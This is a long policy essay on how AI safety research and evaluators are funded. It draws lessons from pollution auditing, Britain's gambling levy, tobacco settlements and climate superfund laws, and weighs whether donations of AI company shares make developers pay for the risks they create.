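Some industries have paid for credible research into their own harms. The Health Effects Institute, an American body founded in 1980 to study air pollution from vehicles, gets about half of its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry, and neither funder chooses its projects. When industry groups disputed two large studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data. In 2000 they confirmed the main findings, so research that carmakers had helped fund supported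 stricter rules on their own products.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment that tested a similar separation for audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment randomly placed some of 473 factories under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The system changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the fee.

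These results bear on American plans to license AI evaluators. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed "independent verification organisations", and California has passed a law setting up a framework for them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped to draft the federal bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A government could take away a lenient evaluator's licence, but if developers may still choose among the licensed evaluators, they have an incentive to choose the most lenient one that keeps its licence. Having the regulator assign the evaluator, as in Gujarat, would remove that choice.

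### Britain's gambling levy

Since April 2025, Britain has used a levy on gambling companies to pay for research, prevention and treatment of harm from gambling. Before that, the companies had to donate something to approved organisations, but they could decide how much, and a few gave token amounts. Most of the money went through a charity, GambleAware. Critics doubted that a charity funded by the industry's donations could be independent of it, but GambleAware insisted that it was.

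Under the levy, companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' stakes after paying out winnings. Online casinos pay the top rate. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money. Half goes to treatment led by the National Health Service, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The main research funder is UK Research and Innovation, the national agency for public research grants. An online casino that keeps £100 million pays £1.1 million, of which £220,000 goes to research. It cannot pay less if it dislikes a study, and it doesn't choose who does the next one.

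A similar levy on AI developers could fund research. A 1% levy on Anthropic would raise $670 million a year. If 20% of that went to research, it would provide $134 million, nearly twice what METR raised in its recent six months of fundraising. Evaluators could then pay salaries closer to those at developers, so their staff would depend less on the hope of a job at the companies they assess.

The levy would stop developers from choosing research questions and deciding which grants to renew, but it would not give researchers access to developers' models and data. Researchers who study how people lose money gambling online still need data from the gambling companies. The problem is worse in AI, where the most important evidence may concern a model that nobody outside the company has used. An AI levy would therefore need to come with a legal right for approved evaluators to inspect models, records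 and training data and to publish what they find, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets.

A levy on AI developers would also need a different way of making companies pay than the gambling levy uses. A gambling company must have a licence to serve British customers even if it operates from abroad, so the regulator can refuse to let it trade in Britain if it doesn't pay. AI developers generally need no such licence. Britain could charge them on their sales to British customers, but those sales are only a small part of their revenue, and a fund for the whole field would need the United States or several countries acting together.

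A government may have its own reasons to avoid bad news, especially if it is trying to attract investment from AI companies. The body awarding the grants should therefore be somewhat independent of ministers, as UK Research and Innovation is meant to be, and should let researchers propose questions that neither the government nor the industry would have asked.

Such a levy could take years to introduce. Parliament gave ministers the power to impose the gambling levy in 2005, and they first used it twenty years later. The change was also hard on existing organisations. GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026, and some charities it supported had to find new funding while the public bodies set up their programmes. If AI safety donors withdrew as soon as a levy passed, evaluators could lose experienced staff to the developers before the first public grants arrived.

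## What do tobacco and climate philanthropy show?

Donors have been paying to counter the harms of tobacco and fossil fuels for decades. Both industries are useful comparisons for AI safety because charities spent money while profitable companies went on causing damage, and governments later tried to make the companies pay. If charity lets an industry avoid paying for the harm it causes, as the worry about moral hazard suggests, these two histories should show some sign of it.

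### Bloomberg's campaign against smoking

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, has funded a campaign against smoking in low- and middle-income countries since 2005. In 2023 his foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, added $420 million over four years, which brought its total commitment to more than $1.58 billion.

The campaign helps governments ban tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, raise tobacco taxes and put graphic warnings on packets. It also pays local groups to campaign for these measures and supports services that help people quit. It doesn't try to make cigarettes less harmful. Bloomberg Philanthropies counts 185 laws in 94 countries that its partners helped develop and carry out. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of those partners, had counted 59 countries after the first ten years.

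Some of Bloomberg's money went towards Uruguay's defence of such laws. Philip Morris International brought an arbitration case against the country in 2010 over its rules on cigarette packets, which required warnings covering 80% of the front and back. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the company's claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

Smoking has declined during the campaign. The Bangladesh Today reports that the global smoking rate fell from 22.8% in 2007 to 16.4% in 2023. Bloomberg Philanthropies reports that the number of strong national tobacco policies rose from 60 in 2007 to 328, and that smokers bought about 820 billion fewer cigarettes in 2024 than in 2012.

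It is much harder to say how much of this was due to Bloomberg's money. His foundation credits the laws it supported with saving 35.2 million lives. The Bangladesh Today attributes the same figure to the World Health Organization (WHO), which credits tobacco control efforts in general. An international treaty on tobacco control also came into force in 2005, the year Bloomberg started, and committed the countries that joined to many of the same policies. Some of the 185 laws would surely have passed without him. But if his money was responsible for only 1% of the lives saved, that is still about 350,000 people, at roughly $4,500 each.

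The campaign also increased what the industry had to pay, because the policies it promoted included tobacco taxes. Smokers bear most of that cost through higher prices, which is compatible with the OECD's version of the polluter-pays principle. The higher prices are also a health measure, since they lead some people to smoke less.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

American cigarette companies had already agreed to pay far more than Bloomberg would give. In 1994 Mississippi sued them to recover what it had spent on medical care for poor people with smoking-related diseases, and other states followed. In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes, in amounts that depend mainly on how many they sell. (The other four states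 had settled separately for roughly $40 billion.) The companies also accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters. In return, the states gave up their claims over these costs, past and future.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, spent heavily on tobacco research and advocacy in the 1990s and helped found the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. But private law firms took most of the financial risk of the states' lawsuits, in return for a share of any winnings. Leaked company documents also badly damaged the industry's defence. Charitable money may have brought the settlement forward by strengthening the evidence and the public's anger, though nobody can say by how much, and it is very unlikely to have delayed the settlement.

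The companies paid, but most of the money did not go to reducing the harm. States could spend it on anything, and in a typical year they spend around 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit. North Carolina, a tobacco-growing state, used some of its early payments to help tobacco farmers. The two biggest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet on the day the deal was signed, so here too smokers paid much of the cost. Money from a levy on AI developers could also go mostly to things other than safety if the law creating the levy did not restrict how it was spent.

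### The Truth Initiative

The settlement did reserve some money for prevention. It created a foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, and required the companies to give it about $1.5 billion for public education in its first five years. Starting in 2000, its "truth" advertisements told teenagers how cigarette companies had misled people. In one, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters.

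In 2005, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the campaign by comparing parts of the United States where teenagers could see many of the advertisements with parts where they could see few. The share of American school pupils who smoked had fallen from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002. Farrelly's team attributed about 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Places with more advertising may have differed in other ways too, but the researchers adjusted for several, including cigarette prices.

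Philip Morris was running its own campaign at the time, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke". Cigarette companies also paid for the "truth" campaign but did not control it. An earlier study by Farrelly's team found that teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements had more negative views of tobacco, whereas those who had seen Philip Morris's were more open to smoking.

Even so, the companies had some influence over the independent campaign because they had negotiated its terms. The settlement barred the foundation from using the money for "vilification" of tobacco companies. One company, Lorillard, argued that the advertisements broke this rule, and the foundation had to fight the case until it won in Delaware's Supreme Court in 2006. Another clause ended most of the companies' payments for public education after 2003 unless they kept at least 99.05% of the market. They lost a little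 of the market to small competitors, so those payments stopped, and the foundation has since relied largely on its invested savings.

### A foundation that health bodies refused

In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the tobacco treaty when he worked at the WHO. The foundation said it would fund independent research on how to end smoking.

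The WHO announced that it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to either. It cited the tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, and said the company had an obvious interest in the research because it sold heated-tobacco products to smokers who wanted an alternative to cigarettes. The WHO also argued that a company that truly wanted a smoke-free world would support taxes, graphic warnings and advertising bans, all of which Philip Morris International opposed. The deans of 17 North American schools of public health also refused the foundation's money.

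This refusal had a drawback, because some of the research might have been useful, and a smoker who cannot quit probably benefits from switching to something less dangerous. But the foundation did little to reassure its critics in its early years. In 2018 it spent more on communications than on research grants, according to an analysis of its tax return by Tess Legg and colleagues in *The Lancet*. The company later reduced its pledge, then ended it in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million.

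Campaigners objected to a cigarette company's offer of nearly $1 billion, although the polluter-pays principle might seem to favor accepting it. They objected because the company could use the gift to improve its reputation while it fought measures that would have reduced its sales. A similar objection would apply to an AI developer that endowed a safety institute while lobbying against compulsory testing, but not if the developer supported a law requiring such testing.

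### What climate donors pay for

Climate philanthropy is much larger than AI safety philanthropy but still a small part of charitable giving. Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation (work that limits climate change) in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). Foundations gave about $6 billion of this. The total was about 2.1% of all giving worldwide.

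An earlier edition, *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on where foundations' money went. The table lists some of its categories. The yearly averages are approximate because they are sums of rounded regional figures.

| Category | Average per year, 2019–2023 | Share of foundation funding |
|---|---|---|
| Clean electricity | $385M | 12% |
| Public engagement, such as grassroots campaigns | $380M | 12% |
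| Governance, diplomacy and legal work | $295M | 9% |
| Challenging fossil fuels | $190M | 6% |
| Removing carbon dioxide | $170M | 5% |
| Cutting emissions from industry | $80M | 2% |

About a quarter of the money went to public engagement, governance and legal work, and challenging fossil fuels, the categories closest to Bloomberg's campaign. The actual share spent on advocacy is probably higher, because a grant for clean electricity may pay for a campaign to change energy law.

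Donors could not have paid for the energy transition. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts foundation funding for clean electricity at $840 million in 2024 and global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025. The first figure is about 0.04% of the second. Foundation funding can achieve very little unless it influences what governments and companies do.

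Polluters have begun to pay for some of their emissions. Carbon taxes and emissions trading raise around $100 billion a year for governments, according to the World Bank, although most of the world's emissions still carry a low price or none. Charging companies for past emissions has proved harder.

### Vermont and New York in court

Vermont passed the first American "climate superfund" law in May 2024, after disastrous floods the previous summer. New York followed in December. Both states wanted large fossil fuel producers to help pay for adaptation, such as better drains and stronger roads. New York planned to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. Each company would pay in proportion to its emissions. The state would not have to show that a company had done anything wrong (*New York appeals climate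 Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026).

New York's plan would have raised $3 billion a year for climate adaptation. Esmaeili and colleagues found that foundations worldwide gave at least $600 million for adaptation in 2023, so one state's charge could have far exceeded their giving. It would not have replaced the money foundations give to cut emissions.

Two federal judges have ruled that federal law overrides New York's climate law. Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled on 31 August 2026 in a case brought by 22 states and several industry groups. Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled on 23 September in a case brought by the federal government, and permanently blocked the law. The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026) reports that the state appealed both rulings on 23 October.

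New York had argued that it was only seeking compensation, not regulating emissions. Judge Castel held that charging producers for their emissions worldwide amounts to regulating those emissions, which states may do only as far as the federal Clean Air Act allows, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). New York's best defence was that its charge would not change what polluters do, even though that effect is why economists like the polluter-pays principle. Both judges also thought that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy.

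Vermont's law was still in force in late 2026, while a federal court considered two challenges to it. WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer argued at a March hearing that nobody can trace a flood in Vermont to oil from Texas or Saudi Arabia. The Supreme Court may settle the matter for both states. In October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a case about whether federal law prevents local governments from suing oil companies under state law over climate damage. The court had not ruled by 20 November, according to Andrée, Christensen and Paul's *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (2026). Another 13 states had considered similar laws during the year, according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026).

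Neither law appears to have raised any money yet. Charities seem to have helped the effort to charge the industry rather than hindered it. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental charity, is supporting Vermont in court. Opponents also regard charitable money as a serious threat. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) complained to the Justice Department that five foreign organisations had funded more than 150 American groups for work that included lobbying, protests and climate lawsuits. Its letter is a partisan attack and doesn't show that this money produced either superfund law.

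When Frazier proposed an AI version of Vermont's law, he expected challenges over retroactive punishment and fair process. The New York judges relied on federal power instead. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Clean Air Act for AI, so developers could not simply reuse the argument that defeated New York. They could if Congress passed an AI law that left no room for state charges.

### Did charity delay payment?

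Tobacco and climate donors mostly paid for regulation, legal work, campaigning and public evidence. They did not buy filters for cigarette factories or scrubbers for oil companies' power stations. Some climate donors do fund carbon dioxide removal, which is closer to cleaning up after the polluter.

| Case | What donors mainly funded | What the industry has paid | Likely effect of charity on payment |
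|---|---|---|---|
| American tobacco before 1998 | Research and advocacy | $206 billion promised over 25 years, plus separate settlements | Perhaps hastened it |
| Tobacco in poorer countries since 2005 | Laws, taxes and campaigns | Higher tobacco taxes, mostly passed on to smokers | Probably hastened it |
| Climate | Clean energy, campaigns, policy and legal work | Carbon charges in some places; apparently nothing yet under the superfund laws | Unclear, with little sign of delay |

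We should be careful with this pattern because we don't know when either industry would have paid without the donors. Tobacco is also famous partly because the campaign against it succeeded, so a fair test would include industries where donors spent money for decades and the companies never paid anything.

Donors hardly ever paid for tobacco or oil companies' own safety work, so they had little company spending to displace. The two cases therefore don't show that funding an industry's safety work makes the industry start paying for it later. They support funding regulation and public evidence more than they count against funding technical research.

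### How AI differs

When Mississippi sued the tobacco companies, it could add up the hospital bills it had already paid, and Vermont could point to damage from a flood. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so governments have no comparable costs to recover. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that donors also lack useful feedback for this reason. Bloomberg could watch smoking rates fall, but a donor to AI safety can count papers, tests and laws without being able to observe whether the chance of a catastrophe has gone down.

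The small number of leading AI developers should make it easier to charge them. The tobacco settlement began with four companies that sold nearly all the cigarettes in America, whereas thousands of companies and billions of people have contributed to climate change. States also reduced the advantage of staying out of the settlement by requiring cigarette makers that hadn't joined to set aside money for each cigarette they sold, in case the state later sued them. A deal between governments and the main AI developers could include a similar charge on any developer that refused to join.

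It may also be possible to make AI safe, which is almost certainly not true of cigarettes. From 1968 until the late 1970s, America's National Cancer Institute ran a programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette, with advice from tobacco company scientists. Low-tar cigarettes became popular, but smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, and in 2001 the institute concluded that the change had brought no meaningful benefit to public health. "Light" brands had also reassured people who might otherwise have quit. Tobacco donors therefore lost little by trying to reduce sales rather than make cigarettes safer. Many AI safety donors want people to have the benefits of AI without the danger, which requires somebody to do the technical research.

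That research can help the companies, as tobacco control never did. A graphic warning on a packet only costs a cigarette company money, but a published method for controlling AI agents can save a developer money and may help it sell more agents. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety philanthropy as unusually technical and closely connected to the industry. They recount how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first AI safety organisations, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the organisation's main donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which became one of the leading AI developers.

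Not all technical research helps developers in this way. The cyberattack tests in Cybench resemble the medical studies that linked smoking to cancer, because a regulator or a court could use their results against a developer. Redwood Research's work on AI control is more like the search for a less hazardous cigarette, though it is more likely to succeed. A donor who strictly followed the tobacco campaigners' example would pay for Cybench and leave AI control to the developers. That would be reasonable if the developers did the work in time, but dangerous otherwise.

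## If the money comes from AI company shares, are developers paying after all?

Michael Bloomberg made his fortune from financial data, so his campaign against smoking is clearly not a case of the tobacco industry paying for the harm it causes. In AI safety, however, much of the money that donors may soon give comes from shares in the companies that create the risk. If one of Anthropic's founders sells shares to fund safety research, it may look as though the developer is paying after all.

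### How much share wealth is there?

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after pricing them at $83 each. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that they hold about 1.69 billion shares, which made the pledge worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when, how much, or to whom they will give, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares.

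About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate giving programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. In October the company also put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns outright. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline.

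OpenAI's largest charitable pool, by contrast, belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation kept a large stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. At the end of 2025, its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The table uses the $83 listing price for every Anthropic row. The employee figures are based on estimates by the news site TechCrunch, as reported by Canelakes.

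| Pool | Value | Who gives up the wealth | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112B | The founders | Revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | All shareholders | Shares already transferred; no timetable for spending |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $20B | The employees | Many cannot move most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46B | All shareholders | Depends on the employees' pledges |
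| OpenAI Foundation | $167B | Nobody new, since the nonprofit already owned it | No minimum payout |

These rows add up to about $415 billion. The OpenAI figure is probably out of date, because the company raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If the foundation still owns about a quarter of OpenAI, its stake is now worth around $300 billion. But the shares are not publicly traded yet. OpenAI has delayed its listing, which is expected in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

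Some established AI safety donors hold AI shares too. Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, also invested early in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report republished by KSL.

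### From share wealth to yearly giving

The best-known estimate of how much charities could receive from these shares comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools: the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. At May 2026 valuations, they came to about $370 billion. If the owners gave away 10% a year, charities would receive about $37 billion.

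Ransohoff calls this "napkin math", and it depends on the founders keeping their promises and share prices holding up. Her figures for the size of the pools look reasonable. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model posted on an internet forum, estimates about $360 billion using her assumption that employees account for $60 billion, and $311 billion using a more cautious one. TechCrunch's later estimate for the employees, including the company's match, is slightly higher than hers.

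The 10% payout is more doubtful. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing, says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and had paid out several hundred million. Even the approved amount is equivalent to about 0.9% of its assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.3 billion in grants a year. Employees may give faster. Many use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. These funds have no deadline for spending the money, but Fortune (2026) reports that they pay out around a quarter of their assets each year.

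Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If the field received 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, it would get $1.85 billion, about as much as its philanthropists expected to give in 2026. The rest might go to global health, animal welfare or children's savings accounts.

### Should those who gain pay?

One reason to think AI shareholders owe this money is the beneficiary-pays principle, which says that people who gain from a harmful activity can owe money for it even if they did not cause it. Suppose a mill's waste kills the fish downstream, so a fisherman upstream can charge more for his catch. He did nothing wrong, but under this principle he owes some of his extra profit to the downstream fishermen who lost their living. Daniel Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) defends a version of this idea, arguing that people who sincerely condemn an injustice should not be content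 to keep what they gained from it.

In *Should the Beneficiaries Pay?* (2015), Robert Huseby rejects the principle, both for climate change and in general. He denies that benefiting from a harm someone else caused gives a person a duty to compensate the victims. To see the appeal of his view, suppose the upstream fisherman has an equally rich sister who won the same amount in a lottery that week. Neither polluted the river, and the victims could use her money just as well as his. It isn't obvious why he should pay and she shouldn't. We do expect someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle to return it, but that is because it still belongs to its original owner, whether or not the buyer gained from the purchase.

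Butt could reply that the fisherman's gain, unlike his sister's, is an effect of the mill's wrongdoing. This reply is strongest when one person's gain is another's loss. It is weaker for AI, because shareholders' gains from a higher share price are not taken from the people at risk.

Huseby's objection matters less for the largest AI fortunes, because their owners helped to create the risk as well as benefiting. The founders run the company, the employees build the models, and the early investors supplied the money, so the polluter-pays principle may apply to them directly. Someone who bought Anthropic shares through a pension fund after the listing is closer to the fisherman, but may not have gained anything. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days after their debut, so a buyer at the opening price had lost about a fifth of their investment.

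Several philosophers combine the two principles. Caney would make a polluter who has a good excuse pay, but only up to the amount he gained. Mintz-Woo and Leroux say that if a company refuses to pay for its emissions, people who gained from them by luck should give those gains to the victims. All three start with who caused the harm, then use gains to limit how much someone owes or to decide who pays next.

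In AI, a combined rule would charge the company first and then its shareholders, up to what they gained from its failure to pay. The developer in the earlier example owes 100 for safety and pays only 40, so its shareholders are 60 richer than they should be, ignoring any accidents. A founder with a tenth of the shares gained 6 of that and would owe 6 as a beneficiary, though perhaps more as one of the people who decided to underpay.

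Under this rule, donors who own AI shares should also pay before donors who don't. A philanthropist whose money comes from supermarkets has at most a duty of rescue, but one who helped finance a developer and grew rich from its shares has a further reason to pay, because she contributed to the risk.

### A founder's gift and a company's debt

Suppose the developer in the example is worth 1,000, so the founder's tenth is worth 100. If she gives 80 of that to charity, she gives up far more than the 6 she gained from the underpayment. But the company is still worth 1,000, spends the same 40 on safety and charges customers the same prices, and the other shareholders lose nothing. If the company instead pays the missing 60, its value falls to about 940, costing the founder 6 and the other shareholders 54.

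The polluter-pays principle is meant to give companies an incentive to be careful. Even a very generous pledge does not provide that incentive, because a founder who pledges 80% of her fortune gives away the same share whether her company is careful or reckless.

Giving shares away could still affect how a founder behaves, because she has less to gain personally from taking risks. If the company saves another 10 by cutting its safety work, a founder who keeps only a fifth of her original shares gains 0.2 instead of 1. But the charity that holds her other shares gains 0.8, and she may care about that too. A founder who plans to spend the money on curing diseases could even come to see raising the share price as a way to do good.

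Anthropic's founders will also keep control as they give. Sataua reports that they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how those votes are cast. This could help safety, since people with less to gain would be making the decisions. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". But the company's bills also create pressure. About $70 billion for computing and infrastructure is due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), and the company has to pay it however much its founders give away.

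The Public Benefit Fund and the matching programme come closer to making the company pay, because they dilute every shareholder's stake. A pension fund that owns Anthropic shares bears part of the cost along with the founders. But this money is not meant mainly for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house, and suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional charities or give money directly to particular groups of people. The amount also depends on Anthropic's value, not on how dangerous its models are, so the fund would grow if the company became more valuable by skipping tests.

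### Can malaria nets pay the debt?

Suppose a founder gives $10 million of shares to a charity that buys malaria nets. At $5 a net, including delivery, the gift pays for 2 million nets and protects about 4 million people. It probably saves many children. Does the gift also pay some of what her company owes to the people it puts at risk?

The donation would have to be restitution, meaning payment of a debt created by a wrong, rather than a gift. A defender of this reading could point out that the families who receive bed nets are among the people AI endangers. A net might reduce a child's chance of dying by more than her share of the AI risk increases it. She would then be safer overall than if neither the founder nor the company had affected her life.

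But she still has a complaint. If a builder leaves a trench uncovered outside a family's house and gives them a smoke alarm, they may be safer overall, but he still has to cover the trench. The family might agree to accept the alarm as compensation, but nobody asked the families who received nets. The 4 million people who received them are about 0.05% of the eight billion at risk, and the rest get nothing. The charity chose those 4 million because they live where malaria is common, not because the company endangered them more than anyone else.

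The founder's gift would look more like restitution if she spent it on AI safety. One person can settle another's debt, as when a mother pays for a window her son broke. If the founder pays for tests that her company should have bought, the public gets the protection it was owed, even though the company didn't pay for it.

| Who pays | What the money buys | Does it reduce the debt to the public? | Does it make risk more expensive for the company? |
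|---|---|---|---|
| Company | AI safety | Yes | Yes, if the amount depends on the risk |
| Founder | AI safety | Yes, for work the company owed | No |
| Company's charitable fund | Malaria nets | No | No |
| Founder | Malaria nets | No | No |

When Amodei announced the pledge by Anthropic's founders in January 2026, he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he warned of wealth concentration that could "break society". The founders do not present the pledge as restitution for putting people at risk. It also differs from a debt because they can revoke it.

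Wealth from AI company shares could be restitution for a different harm. If AI puts translators out of work, and if that wrongs them, the Public Benefit Fund could pay them part of what they are owed. Those payments would not count towards the cost of preventing a catastrophe, just as a factory that pays its injured workers still has to clean up the river it polluted.

### When share prices fall

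Even if share wealth doesn't cover what developers owe, it could still pay for a lot of safety work, but the budget would depend on the stock market. TechCrunch valued Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and its matching shares at about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95. A few days later, at $87.64, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

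Larger falls are common after big listings. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a copy of a CBS report, cites the financial firm Truist's study of 32 of the biggest listings ever. Shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading.

The Next Web argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI will shrink just as the case for auditing it gets stronger. That depends on why the shares fall. If AI turns out to be less capable than investors expected, the danger is probably smaller too, and a smaller budget may be enough. If the shares fall because an AI agent has shut down a hospital network, the field will have less money when it needs more. High interest rates could also bring the shares down, and the models would then be as dangerous as before while developers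 looked for costs to cut.

AI safety has suddenly lost a major funder before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, became one of the field's larger donors within months. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants.

Donors can prepare for a fall in share prices by selling some shares while prices are high. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in AI shares and gives away a tenth of its assets each year. If the price halves, its yearly budget falls from $100 million to $50 million. If it had first sold $300 million of the shares, it could have kept giving $100 million for three years without selling any more. It could also pay several years of a grant upfront, so that an evaluator doesn't have to lay off staff when share prices fall. Most of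 Anthropic's shareholders cannot sell yet, because they have to wait up to 180 days after the listing.

### Donors who profit from faster AI

A donor with AI shares may also lose money if her grants succeed. For example, a foundation that holds $10 billion of a developer's shares might consider spending $10 million on a campaign for compulsory testing before release. If the resulting law reduced the value of the shares by 5%, the foundation would lose another $500 million. A foundation with no AI shares would only have to consider the $10 million.

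Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which deals with part of this problem. They can't get richer from a rise in the share price, so they have no personal financial reason to oppose a strict law. But the nonprofit can still lose money that could have funded other causes its donors care about. Donors who believe they are spending the money well may take that loss as seriously as a personal one.

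Some shareholders fund campaigns for rules that could cost them money. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This is some evidence that a financial interest does not determine what a donor supports. But a company that already spends heavily on safety may gain from a law that forces its rivals to do the same, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

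If a donor gave up her AI company shares, somebody else would own them, probably an investor with no interest in safety grants. Owning the shares doesn't make her worse than that investor, but it does make her a less trustworthy judge of policies that would slow AI down. She could leave grants related to those policies to funders who don't own AI shares and concentrate on others, such as grants for research on protecting models from theft.

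### Grantees who check the donor's company

The problem is worse when the money pays for someone to examine the company whose shares the donor holds. METR gave up little by refusing money from developers' employees when those employees had modest wealth, but Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, and many will become millionaires. If more of the field's money comes from people like them, METR will have to turn down more of it.

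The OpenAI Foundation is even closer to the company it might pay others to examine. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that all but one of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of its critics, asks whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". A research group that wanted to publish a damaging report on OpenAI would have good reason to worry about asking those directors for its next grant.

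A donor can give up control by putting the money in a pooled fund whose staff choose the grants without consulting her. Donors could also fund scrutiny of other companies, with Anthropic's shareholders paying for research on OpenAI's models and OpenAI's foundation paying for research on Anthropic's. That would remove researchers' reason to go easy on the donor's company, but it could give them a reason to be unfairly harsh on its rival.

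Neither arrangement deals with a pooled fund that keeps its money in AI shares. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models, and publishing it would reduce the share price by 10%. At the listing price, the Public Benefit Fund and the employee programme would lose nearly $14 billion between them. Even if nobody threatened them, the evaluator's staff would know that an honest report might shrink the budgets of half the organisations in their field, including their own.

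### Sell or hold?

Selling the shares would remove most of these conflicts. An evaluator funded from government bonds and ordinary company shares can criticise Anthropic without endangering its grant. Selling also protects the budget against a crash in AI shares, and American charities can generally sell donated shares with little or no tax on the gain. A donor who thinks developers are wrongfully endangering people may also not want to profit from them, whatever she does with the money.

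Selling shares does little to restrain the developer. When a foundation sells its Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, another investor buys them, and the company has as much money as before. Enough sellers could lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money later, but a few charities are unlikely to have much effect on a company worth over $1 trillion.

One argument for keeping the shares is that shareholders can vote for safer policies. This argument is weak at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. It is stronger for the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and should not give up that control lightly. But control only helps if the foundation's directors are willing to overrule the company's board, and nearly all of them also sit on that board.

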